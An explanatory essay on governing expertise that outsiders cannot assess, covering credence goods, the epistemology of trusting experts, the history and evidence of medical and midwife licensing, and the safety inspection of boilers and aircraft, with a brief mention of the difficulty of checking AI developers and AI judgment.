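# How societies govern expertise that outsiders cannot fully assess, from medicine and aviation to AI

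## Why outsiders cannot check an expert's judgment

Most people depend every day on experts whose judgment they cannot check. Patients rely on doctors, passengers on aircraft engineers, and legislators on scientific advisers. Since the sixteenth century, governments and professions have built institutions to make this dependence safer, usually after a disaster or a scandal. They license practitioners, inspect products, have experts review each other's work, put organisations under outside scrutiny and collect reports of errors. Since 2023, governments and companies have tried to extend these arrangements to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

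The difficulty is plainest in medicine. Suppose a surgeon tells a woman with back pain that she needs two vertebrae fused. He says the pain comes from a pinched nerve root, but it may come from a muscle, and she cannot tell which. Even if he is right, she does not know whether she needs the operation, because back pain often eases without one. Afterwards, she will not know whether he did it well, because the pain might have gone away anyway, and it may persist even after a flawless operation.

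*Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* (Lenza, Buchbinder and colleagues, 2017) followed patients at a hospital in São Paulo whose insurers had suggested a second opinion after a surgeon elsewhere recommended spinal surgery. A rehabilitation doctor and an orthopaedic surgeon who did not operate on spines examined each patient separately, without knowing what the first surgeon had said. If both favoured surgery, or they could not agree, the case went to a board of nine senior spine surgeons. Of the 425 patients who completed the process, 143 (33.6%) were advised to have surgery, including only 66 (15.5%) who were advised to have the same operation. Another 47 were judged to have no spinal condition at all. Sixty more patients, who were likelier than average to be candidates for surgery, dropped out before the board could see them. If the board had judged them as it judged the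 rest, the share advised to have surgery would rise only to about 37%.

The study doesn't prove the first surgeons wrong. It compared opinions with other opinions, and the insurers who prompted the second opinions would have had to pay for the operations. But a patient who got both answers would have had no way to judge for herself which was right.

### Credence goods

Surgery is what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A later article, *The Economics of Credence Goods*, gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a shopper can judge by inspecting it before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which she can judge after consuming it. A patient may be unable to judge an operation even afterwards.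 *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels just as well as one who has lost a diseased one. The same article notes that bad outcomes are no better a guide. A wisdom tooth that was perfectly sound at the last check-up may later start to ache, so the ache does not show that the dentist missed anything.

This problem arises from an information asymmetry, in which one party to a transaction knows something relevant that the other does not. Such asymmetries are common, and many disappear with time. The seller of a used car knows more about it than the buyer does, but the buyer will learn its condition after a few months of driving. The buyer of a credence good may never learn whether it was what she needed, and the expert who advises her is often also the seller.

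There is some evidence that medical knowledge protects people from unnecessary treatment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may also be healthier, or warier of surgery for other reasons, so unnecessary treatment may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is what one would expect if patients who can question a recommendation get fewer doubtful ones.

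### Incompetence, dishonesty and honest disagreement

A surgeon may give bad advice because he lacks skill or because he wants the fee. Or he may be skilled and honest, but equally skilled colleagues would have advised something else. The patient cannot tell these cases apart, and the São Paulo figures are compatible with any mixture of them, but they call for different remedies.

Training and examinations address lack of skill, but they don't stop a skilled surgeon from talking patients into operations they don't need, and may even make him more persuasive. A society can discourage such dishonesty by removing the reward for it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer take this to be the point of separating doctors from pharmacies, since a doctor who earns nothing from the drugs has no financial reason to prescribe too many. A society can also preserve the evidence. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the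 old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car, so that the owner can see that it was replaced and perhaps whether it was broken. Hospitals have done something similar with tissue committees, groups of doctors who review the organs that surgeons have removed. *Technology and Pain*, a 1988 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, credits these committees and the American College of Surgeons with discouraging what doctors jokingly called "acute remunerative appendicitis". It also argues that the committees made surgeons reluctant to operate when the signs were unclear, and that there are worse things than losing a normal appendix to a capable surgeon.

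That complaint shows what happens when a remedy for dishonesty is applied to honest uncertainty. When competent experts disagree in good faith, there is nobody to punish. The patient needs to know that the question is open, and the field needs better studies. Disagreement of some kind is common. The systematic review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* reports that, among surgical cancer cases where researchers could compare the two opinions directly, the advice was identical in 68% and differed in a major way in 16%. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a scoping review, quotes an earlier finding that, across conditions, second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 10% to 62% of cases, and warns that the studies on spinal surgery are of poor quality. Germany now entitles patients with statutory insurance to a second opinion before certain operations, as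 *Second opinion opportunity declined* describes, but if the two experts disagree, patients still have to work out which one to believe.

### Why it can be rational to trust without checking

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In his influential paper *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig asked whether it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word, without any evidence of one's own.

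Suppose an expert has good reasons to believe something, for instance that fusing a patient's vertebrae will help. The patient has no such reasons herself, but she may have good reasons to believe that the expert does, since he trained for years, examined her and studied the scan. Hardwig thought this was enough to make her belief that the surgery will help rational, even if she could not follow the expert's reasoning if he explained it.

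Hardwig admits that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are odd, because they are not evidence for the expert's claim. When a patient learns that her surgeon has studied the scan, the case for the operation gets no stronger, since the scan already contained the evidence for it. A chain of people who trust one another also has to end with someone who has examined the evidence. Hardwig accepts such reasons because the alternative is worse. If people could rationally believe only what they had evidence for themselves, they would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew. Someone who tried to work everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

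Experts also rely on work they cannot check themselves. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data alone, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced.

Under Hardwig's argument, a patient may raise objections, but she must let the surgeon and his peers decide whether they are good ones. If the experts are divided, she should suspend belief or, if she cannot, choose on grounds that she admits are not rational. A patient in pain usually cannot suspend belief, since waiting is itself a choice of treatment. The one important exception is that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among experts because they can test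 the argument, while an outsider can judge only the person making it.

### What a novice can find out about experts

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked what a novice could learn about two experts with opposite views while remaining a novice. He thought Hardwig had passed over this question too quickly. Goldman found five kinds of evidence the novice could use, each with a weakness.

A layperson can listen to two surgeons argue. Most of their premises will be beyond her, but she may notice that one surgeon answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater knowledge, though an inconclusive one, since well-coached witnesses also answer quickly and smoothly.

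An outsider can look at credentials. A degree or an accreditation records other experts' judgment that the holder has mastered what they consider fundamental, so it is about as reliable as their judgment. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health professions, which Dawes thought had many credentials but little proven expertise.

Counting heads seems more solid, and here Goldman did some mathematics. Let H be the hypothesis that the patient needs surgery, X the event that a first surgeon believes H, and Y the event that a second one does. The value of their agreement depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false:

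P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The second bracket on the right is the second surgeon's contribution. If he repeats whatever the first surgeon says, he is just as likely to agree when the first is mistaken, so the bracket equals 1 and his agreement adds nothing. The bracket is also 1 if he follows the first surgeon only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not H is true.

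Suppose a surgeon is twice as likely to recommend an operation to a patient who needs it as to one who does not, and a patient starts with even odds of needing it. One recommendation raises those odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If an equally reliable second surgeon independently reaches the same view, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second surgeon simply defers to the first, they stay at 67%. Hiding the first opinion from the doctors who give the second, as the São Paulo hospital did, prevents this deference.

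Patients can seldom tell whether a colleague who agrees with their doctor reached that view independently, and Goldman adds that people in the same field often share influences even if they never confer. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady agrees that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general.

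A novice can also consider whether an expert has a stake in the conclusion. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund analyses they expect to turn out well, so the gap does not necessarily mean that anyone distorted a result. Either way, knowing who paid is a useful warning for a novice, and this information is relatively easy to get. It does not help her choose between two experts when both have a stake, or when a whole field shares one.

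Goldman put most hope in track records. Only an astronomer can predict today that the sun will be eclipsed over Santa Fe on a certain date, but anyone in the street there can check the prediction when the day comes. An expert who is repeatedly right has shown that she knows something, and a novice can see this without learning any astronomy. Goldman notes that such records are often unavailable; a juror, for example, cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right. Credence goods pose a deeper problem, because the method works only if the answer eventually becomes plain, and for the patient with the fused vertebrae it may never do so. Goldman suggests that novices can watch whether treated systems recover faster than untreated ones. But a single patient is either treated or untreated, so another expert has to collect the cases and make the comparison.

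### What each mechanism examines

The institutions that govern expertise can be seen as ways of gathering evidence about experts and their work on outsiders' behalf. Licensing makes it illegal to practise or operate without permission from an authority that has checked the applicant. Inspection tests the thing that the public will use. In peer review, others in the same field assess an expert's work. Independent oversight is scrutiny by a body that the expert or firm does not control and cannot dismiss. Under confidential incident reporting, practitioners report errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to a body that protects their identity.

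| Mechanism | What it examines | In the patient's case | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The person | The surgeon's training and examinations | Bad or self-interested advice from a qualified surgeon |
| Inspection | The product | The screws and rods that hold the vertebrae | A sound implant in someone who did not need it |
| Peer review | The work | Colleagues' reading of her scan and notes | A mistake that the whole field shares |
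| Independent oversight | The organisation | The hospital's staffing, infection rates and handling of complaints | One poor decision in a well-run hospital |
| Confidential incident reporting | The failure | A nurse's report that the team nearly operated on the wrong vertebra | Harm that nobody noticed |

Most medical safeguards are unlikely to catch an unnecessary operation. If a licensed surgeon performs it well, with good implants, in a decent hospital, nothing has visibly gone wrong and nobody has an incident to report. Only peer review has much chance of catching it.

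### Who checks the checker

Whoever writes the surgeon's examination, tests the implant or rereads the scan must either understand the subject or rely on someone who does. A patient can ask another doctor whether her surgeon has sound reasons for a belief, but she then relies on that doctor too. In Hardwig's view, this extends and refines her dependence on experts without ending it.

Courts face the same regress. Goldman recounts that from 1923 to 1993, the governing test in American courts admitted scientific testimony only if its basis was generally accepted in the relevant field. A judge who could not assess an expert therefore asked, in effect, what other experts thought. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced this single test with four criteria, which still included general acceptance, along with peer review. Legislators have the same difficulty. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, argues that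 public decision-makers cannot avoid relying on expert testimony, that expert disciplines also rely on one another, and that deference, however reasonable, tends to close off debate. He also doubts that requiring individuals to master every complex field themselves would solve the problem.

By Goldman's arithmetic, adding another checker helps despite the regress, as long as that checker's mistakes are at least partly independent of the others'. But the people who know enough to check a surgeon are mostly surgeons, with the same teachers, the same habits and often the same interests. In São Paulo's arrangement, the first two reviewers did not operate on spines, but the nine people who made the final decision on surgery did. If a patient then chose to have the operation at that hospital, one of the nine, picked at random, performed it. The nine therefore had something to gain from the answer,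 but reviewers with less to gain would very likely have known less about spines.

Advanced AI raises this problem in two ways. First, outsiders may be unable to check the safety claims of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because these companies employ many of the people competent to dispute them. Second, it is unclear whether anyone can check an AI system's own judgment, such as its answer to a patient who asks whether she needs an operation. A second surgeon can at least retrace the first one's reasoning, because they had much the same training, but even the makers of an AI system cannot fully explain how it arrives at an answer.

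## Licensing of doctors and midwives, from 1518

In 1511 the English Parliament made the clergy responsible for deciding who could practise as a doctor. Anyone who wanted to practise medicine in London, or within seven miles of it, needed the approval of the Bishop of London or the Dean of St Paul's. A bishop was no better able than a patient to judge a physician's skill, so the Act required him to call in four doctors to help. In 1518, after a group of physicians led by Thomas Linacre petitioned him, Henry VIII gave the job to the doctors themselves. His charter founded the College of Physicians of London, with power to license physicians in the same area and to punish those who practised badly or without permission.

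Thomas Bonham, who had a medical degree from Cambridge, tested those powers. The College's examiners failed him, and when he went on practising, the College fined and imprisoned him. Bonham sued. In 1610 the judge Edward Coke found for him, partly because the College was entitled to half of the fines and had therefore acted as a judge in its own cause. Medical licensing has continued to raise similar suspicions, since the doctors who examine newcomers gain from having fewer competitors.

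By the 1850s about twenty universities, colleges and other bodies in Britain and Ireland were awarding medical qualifications, to very different standards. The Medical Act of 1858 set up what is now the General Medical Council to keep a single register, so that the public could "distinguish qualified from unqualified practitioners". Most seats on the council went to the bodies that awarded the qualifications. Unregistered healers could still treat patients, but they could not claim to be registered, sue for unpaid fees or hold most public medical posts. This made registration closer to certification (a formal finding that someone meets a standard) than to a full licence.

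### How American doctors came to set the standard

Most American states had dropped their early medical licensing laws by the mid-nineteenth century. Illinois brought licensing back in 1877, as Anderson, Brown and colleagues recount in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020). The new State Board of Health could examine anyone who had not graduated from a recognised medical school, and a year later the board estimated that at least 1,400 non-graduates had left the state. Other legislatures copied the law, and by 1900 most states required doctors to have a licence.

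Frank Dent challenged one of these laws. He had practised in West Virginia for about six years when the state began to require ten years' practice there, a diploma from a reputable medical college or a pass in an examination. Dent had a diploma, but from a college of "eclectic" medicine, a tradition that relied heavily on plant remedies. The state board, which orthodox doctors controlled, refused to accept it, and a court fined him $50 for practising anyway. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction. Justice Stephen Field wrote that everyone may need a doctor, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill which he possesses". He concluded that patients must rely on a licence from an authority that can judge. Field added that the requirements had to relate to the profession and be attainable by reasonable study. The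 Court did not consider whether Dent's patients did any worse than other doctors' patients.

A state that required a diploma from a reputable college needed someone to judge which colleges were reputable. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, set up a council in 1904 to inspect and grade them. The Carnegie Foundation then sent Abraham Flexner, a former headmaster with no medical training, to visit all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada, and the council shared its findings with him. His 1910 report described schools that relied on students' fees for income, had hardly any laboratories and admitted people who had not finished high school, and he wanted most of them to close.

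The United States had about 160 medical schools in 1904, 131 in 1910, 95 in 1915 and 85 in 1920. The number was already falling before Flexner published his report, so he was not solely responsible for the decline. State boards had been demanding longer courses and better laboratories, which small commercial schools could not afford. The boards also made the private gradings effective, because a school whose graduates could not get a licence soon had no students.

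Seven of the schools Flexner visited trained Black doctors. He thought only two, Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville, were worth developing, and the other five had closed by 1923. Some of these were very poorly equipped, but most white schools refused Black students, so people who might have attended the five had few alternatives. Many Black patients also depended on Black doctors, because white doctors and hospitals turned them away or treated them badly. Closing the weak schools could help these patients only if they could then find better doctors, and Flexner's plan did little to ensure that.

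### The parts of a licence

A licence usually combines training, an examination, a protected scope of practice (a list of tasks that only licence holders may perform) and a way to revoke the licence. These parts varied considerably across the American midwifery laws of the early twentieth century, which Anderson and colleagues describe.

Mississippi officials judged a midwife on her character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases, and required neither a diploma nor an examination. California, Washington and Wisconsin required midwives to graduate from a recognised school and pass an examination set by the state's medical board. One surviving Wisconsin examination paper has twelve questions, including how to tell whether the baby is in a normal position and what symptoms kidney trouble causes in a pregnant woman.

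Several states also limited what licensed midwives could do. New York, Maryland and West Virginia banned them from using forceps, giving drugs or even performing vaginal examinations. New Jersey and Washington required them to call a doctor if labour became abnormal. These limits protected mothers from midwives attempting births beyond their skill, and also reserved the difficult births for doctors.

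Discipline has often been the weakest part of licensing. Center for Health Journalism's *License Overdrive* quotes a White House finding that many American licensing boards do little monitoring. They wait for complaints, and only a small fraction of those from consumers lead to disciplinary action. A patient who cannot tell that her treatment was unnecessary will not complain about it. Regular rechecking of doctors came much later than licensing, so doctors could traditionally keep their licences after their knowledge was out of date.

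### The American midwifery laws, 1900 to 1940

The effect of licensing doctors is hard to measure because medicine, sanitation and incomes were all improving at the same time. Midwife licensing offers a better test. In 1900 midwives attended roughly half of American births, usually at home and with no other professional present, so a mother's survival depended closely on one person's skill. Eight states then required midwives to be licensed. Another 22 introduced the requirement in different years between 1900 and 1940, and the rest never did.

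Anderson and colleagues copied the numbers of maternal deaths from the Census Bureau's annual volumes, which covered ten states in 1900 and all 48 by 1933. This gave them 1,296 observations, each for one state in one year, and for 18 states they had figures from both before and after the law. On average, 648 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. The basic equation was:

ln M(s,t) = b₀ + b₁L(s,t) + b₂X(s,t) + v(s) + w(t) + e(s,t)

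M is the maternal death rate in state s and year t. L is 1 if midwives needed a licence and 0 if they did not. X is the state's other characteristics, and e is the variation left unexplained. The term v(s) removes lasting differences between states, such as one state being poorer than another, and w(t) removes changes that affected the whole country, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. b₁ therefore compares the change in the death rate in a state that adopted licensing with the change over the same period in states that did not.

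With no other characteristics included, b₁ was −0.076, a fall of about 7%. The estimate barely changed when the researchers accounted for population, rules for doctors, women's suffrage, public health spending, and deaths from typhoid and non-lung tuberculosis (proxies for dirty water and milk). It was −0.077 when they also let each state follow its own long-run trend. They put the fall at 7% to 8%, or about 44 fewer deaths per 100,000 births. An earlier version, *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare* (2016), had put it at 6% to 7%. This difference is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the standard error of the estimate with state trends makes it compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

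Those percentages cover all mothers, including those who never saw a midwife. If midwives attended 40% of births and only their patients benefited, maternal deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

The most obvious objection is that a state that licensed midwives may also have been improving mothers' health in other ways. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that deaths had started to fall faster before the laws came in. They also looked at deaths that midwives could not have prevented. If doctors and nurses had become more careful about germs, deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unconnected with childbirth should have fallen too, but they did not. Deaths from influenza, malaria and tuberculosis of the lungs did not fall either.

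Doctors and midwives might also have hidden deaths from childbed fever, an infection of the reproductive tract, by recording another cause. But deaths attributed to the causes they would most likely have used did not increase after licensing. The number of hospital cots for newborns, a rough measure of the move to hospital births, did not increase either, although the researchers had figures from before and after the law for only five states.

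These checks leave some room for doubt. A campaign aimed only at childbirth, such as new clinics for expectant mothers, could have cut maternal deaths without affecting tetanus or influenza. The researchers controlled for some programmes of this kind but could not observe them all. A separate analysis of 539 towns and cities from 1900 to 1917 suggested a fall of 19% to 22%, but the estimate shrank to 6.7%, and was only marginally significant, once each city was allowed its own trend. The cities that adopted licensing were evidently following a different trend from the others.

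The results look more like a real effect than a coincidence. The fall in deaths was larger in urban areas, where officials seem to have enforced the laws more strictly. It was also concentrated in states with larger Black populations, where more mothers relied on midwives. The researchers could analyse deaths by race only for a shorter period. They found a fall of 5.4% among nonwhite mothers and 1.5% among white mothers, but neither figure was statistically significant.

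It is less clear which requirements made the laws work. In the published figures, deaths fell by about 5% where a midwife could qualify with basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Requiring an examination made no difference to this figure, although *Licensing of Midwives and Maternal Mortality* (2016), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the earlier version, had reported a larger effect where midwives had to pass an examination or graduate from a school. Requiring a school diploma raised the estimated fall to nearly 13%, but with only five such states the researchers could not rule out that all three kinds of law worked equally well.

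Much of the benefit may therefore have come from teaching midwives to wash their hands, leave forceps alone and recognise danger signs. A state could have offered such lessons without banning anyone, though fewer midwives might have attended. Licensing may also have reduced maternal deaths by discouraging midwives from performing abortions, which were dangerous. The statistics did not separate abortion deaths from other maternal deaths until 1930, so some of the fall may have had nothing to do with skill at delivery.

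Licensing could have harmed mothers by leaving them with nobody to call. The census shows no fall in the number of women who gave midwifery as their occupation, but it missed many of the untrained neighbours and relatives who attended a birth or two a year. Total deaths still fell, and the totals include any deaths these women caused or could have prevented.

### When stricter rules bought little

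Studies of other occupations are much less favourable to licensing. In 2015 the White House published *Occupational Licensing*, a review by the Treasury, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Department of Labor. Stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of the 12 studies it covered, and with significantly higher prices in 9 of 11, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Occupational Licenses Keep Consumers Safer?* (2015).

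The count of 2 in 12 is weaker evidence about medicine than it seems. Half of the studies concerned teachers, as the Center for Health Journalism points out, and one of those six found an improvement. Of the two on dentistry, one found no effect on tooth decay, while the other found fewer cavities and broken teeth where entry requirements were tougher. Most such studies also compare strict licensing with looser licensing. Anderson and colleagues compared licensing with no licensing, and the first few lessons in hygiene may well save more lives than an extra year of college.

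The most detailed modern evidence on licensing comes from home repairs. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a million requests on an American website where customers describe a job and electricians, painters and other professionals bid for it. Professionals could upload proof of a licence, and the site displayed a badge once it had checked the document, typically about six days later. The company's staff said the delay was effectively random, so the researchers could compare the same person's bids shortly before and after the badge appeared.

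The badge made no detectable difference to a professional's chance of being hired, whereas a first customer review raised that chance immediately. In a separate national survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1% put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61% were sure the person they hired had a licence, and most of those had found out when they signed the contract. Some people may have assumed all professionals had one.

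Customers can benefit from a licensing law even if they don't think about it, so the researchers also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser requirements. Where the rules were stricter, fewer professionals bid and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. In the version published in 2024, Farronato and colleagues also report some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

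Farronato and colleagues warn that a rating can reflect only what the customer notices. She can see that a new socket works, but probably not whether the wiring behind it will start a fire in ten years. Even a million requests may contain too few disasters to show whether strict licensing makes a difference. Their results are good evidence that strict licensing adds little for painters, whose work people can inspect, but ratings are a poor measure of quality for credence goods.

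### Whom licensing protects

Many economists suspect that licensing exists mainly to benefit people who already have licences. The Mackinac Center, a free-market research group in Michigan, quotes the economist George Stigler's hypothesis that any occupation with enough political power will "seek to control entry". Practitioners are the ones who lobby, because each of them gains a lot from higher prices that cost each customer only a little. New laws often exempt people already in the trade, who can then support strict requirements they will never have to meet.

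Licensing proposals tend to come from the trades themselves. *Why Licensing Fails*, published by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing laws, reports on nearly 500 official reviews of whether an occupation should need a licence. Industry insiders were behind 83% of the proposals and consumers behind 4%. A trade's support for a rule does not show that the rule is useless, but the figures are hard to reconcile with strong public demand for protection.

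Professions also dispute who may do which work. The economist Morris Kleiner, in papers submitted to the Senate Judiciary Committee, gives the example of dental hygienists, who cannot open their own offices where the law reserves the work for dentists. Michigan's medical associations have opposed letting nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision, according to the Mackinac Center. The doctors say they are worried about patients' safety. They may well be, but they would also lose business, and an outsider cannot easily tell which concern explains their opposition.

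American doctors campaigned to license midwives with the same mixture of motives. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. Yet several studies from the time, cited by Anderson and colleagues, found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. Doctors may have attended harder births, but they also used forceps too freely and carried infections from their other patients. Most states already licensed doctors, but a licence certified that a doctor knew what the profession taught, which did little to protect patients from deadly practices that were common in the profession.

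The campaign served the doctors' interests, but the laws it produced probably saved mothers' lives, so the motives behind a licensing law are a poor guide to its effects. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, gave a more useful test in his *Prepared Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2016). He argued that the case for licensing is strongest where a bad practitioner can do serious harm, or where customers cannot easily judge quality beforehand, and he contrasted pilots and doctors with florists and barbers. The economist Hayne Leland had reached a similar conclusion in a formal model of minimum standards, which also implied that a profession that set its own standard would tend to set it too high.

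Furman's test should also require that training can remove the ignorance that causes the harm. Midwifery met both conditions, since childbed fever was often fatal and a nurse could teach the basic precautions quickly. House painting fails Furman's original test. Spinal surgery passes it but doesn't always meet the added requirement, as the disagreements in São Paulo suggest. That requirement also applies to proposals to license AI developers, because an examiner can only test for knowledge that somebody already has.

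## Inspection of boilers, drugs and aircraft before use, 1838 to 1962

During the nineteenth century, governments began to examine the things that experts made as well as the experts. A steamboat engineer's licence could give passengers some information about him, but not about the boiler he tended. An inspector can test a boiler under more strain than it should ever face in service, and one check of a design can protect everyone who uses it. But the inspector has to know what makes the thing dangerous, and in the 1830s hardly anyone on the American rivers knew this about boilers.

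### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries ran on high-pressure boilers, typically iron cylinders 42 inches across with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) attributes this to the boilers' water pumps, which ran off the main drive shaft and so stopped when the boat did. The crew kept the fires burning to save time, and as the water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal and weakened it.

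Engineers knew that low water in a boiler was dangerous, but not why. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. After an explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory, but few people on the rivers read their report.

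Alabama began requiring steamboat inspections in 1826, and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* notes that these laws covered only travel within each state. In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety law that summer. Inspectors had to examine every boiler twice a year, but the law did not specify what to look for. Their only income was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection, so they had little reason to be strict. Even an honest inspector could not tell by looking whether a boiler would burst. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

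The Act of 1852 created a federal inspection service at the government's expense. Once a year, an inspector filled each boiler with water and pumped it to one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split during the test without exploding. The Act capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required an adequate water supply and a safety valve locked in a case so that crews could not tamper with it. Inspectors also licensed engineers, some of whom had trained for only three months.

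Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled on the western rivers each year, and how many explosions and deaths there were per person-mile (one passenger or crew member travelling one mile). Their figures give these totals:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
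| 1839–52 | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

The explosion rate fell by about three-quarters after the Act of 1852, but it had also fallen by more than half after the weak Act of 1838, which suggests that something other than inspection was making boats safer. Langlois and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each Act after allowing for the long-run trend, the age of the boats and how many people they carried. They found no detectable effect from the 1838 Act and estimated that the 1852 Act cut the explosion rate by about 65%, with a statistical uncertainty range of a third to four-fifths.

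They also projected the earlier pattern forward and estimated that, without the change in 1852, there would have been about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The gap between projected and actual explosions shrank from about 17 in 1853 to 4 in 1860, so the Act may mostly have brought forward improvements that would have come later anyway.

The 1852 Act covered all the western rivers at once, so there is no comparison group, unlike with the midwifery laws, which came into force in different states at different times. Other things were also changing. Pumps that worked while the boat was docked came into wide use just before the Act, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues suspect that this research did more for safety than the regulations, though their figures cannot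 separate the two effects. The death counts are also rough. For one explosion in July 1852, US Deadly Events' *1852 — July 5, Steamboat St. James Boiler Explosion/Fire, Lake Pontchartrain, LA* lists estimates of the deaths from 38 to 50. Still, the sudden drop in explosions after 1852 is hard to explain without the pressure tests.

### Insurers, Lloyd's Register and the boiler code of 1914

The steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers, and insurers did much of the checking on land. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to the boilers it insured and could refuse cover if the owner did not make repairs. If a careless inspection led to an explosion, the company might have to pay for the damage, so it had a better reason to be strict than the $5 inspectors did. But an owner could go without insurance, and an insurer had no financial reason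 to prevent harm that its policies did not cover.

Ship insurers had faced the same problem a century earlier. The underwriters who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London often insured ships they had never seen. In 1760 they formed the society that became Lloyd's Register, which sent surveyors to examine ships and published a grade for each one's hull and equipment. Such organisations, called classification societies, later also wrote rules for building ships. Shipowners usually pay for the surveys and can move to a rival society, so the societies face some of the same pressure to be lenient that the inspectors of 1838 faced.

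In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack hidden where two plates overlapped. Massachusetts adopted detailed rules for boilers in 1907, and other states began to write their own, so manufacturers faced a different standard in each. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers responded with a model code, dated 1914. It included a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler could safely run:

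P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

S is the strength of the metal, t the thickness of the wall, E the strength of the joint as a fraction of the solid plate's, R the boiler's radius and F a safety factor, normally 5. Suppose a Mississippi steamboat's boiler was made of iron that tore at 45,000 pounds per square inch, with joints 60% as strong as the plate. With a quarter-inch wall and a radius of 21 inches, the formula allows a pressure of 64 pounds per square inch, far below the cap of 110 in the 1852 Act. The code became law only where states and cities adopted it, and insurers' inspectors often checked that manufacturers had followed it. Officials who didn't know how to design a boiler could thus rely on a standard written by experts.

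### Aircraft

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the US Department of Commerce power over aircraft and pilots. Many aviation companies had lobbied for it because crashes were frightening away customers and investors. The system that grew out of it has four parts.

The government first approves the aircraft's design. The manufacturer submits drawings and calculations, load-tests the structure to show that it is strong enough, and flies a prototype. If the design passes, it receives a type certificate, so the government need not repeat this work for every aircraft. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly. The crew need licences, and pilots must pass medical examinations and tests of skill to get theirs. Licensed mechanics must keep the aircraft in good repair, and the government can ground it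 or order changes if a fault is found.

The government's power to ground aircraft proved useful in 1931, after a Fokker airliner crashed in Kansas and killed all eight people aboard, including the football coach Knute Rockne. Investigators suspected that moisture had weakened the glue in its wooden wing, damage that nobody could see from outside. The government temporarily barred similar Fokkers from carrying passengers and required airlines to open up the wings for inspection.

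Tests can also mislead the people who run them. In 1954 two British Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air after roughly 900 and 1,300 flights, killing 56 people. The manufacturer had repeatedly pressurised a section of cabin to imitate years of flying, and it had survived many times more simulated flights than either aircraft completed. But engineers had earlier put the same section under twice its normal pressure to prove its strength, which stretched the metal around the weak points and made it more resistant to cracking than the metal in the aircraft that passengers flew in.

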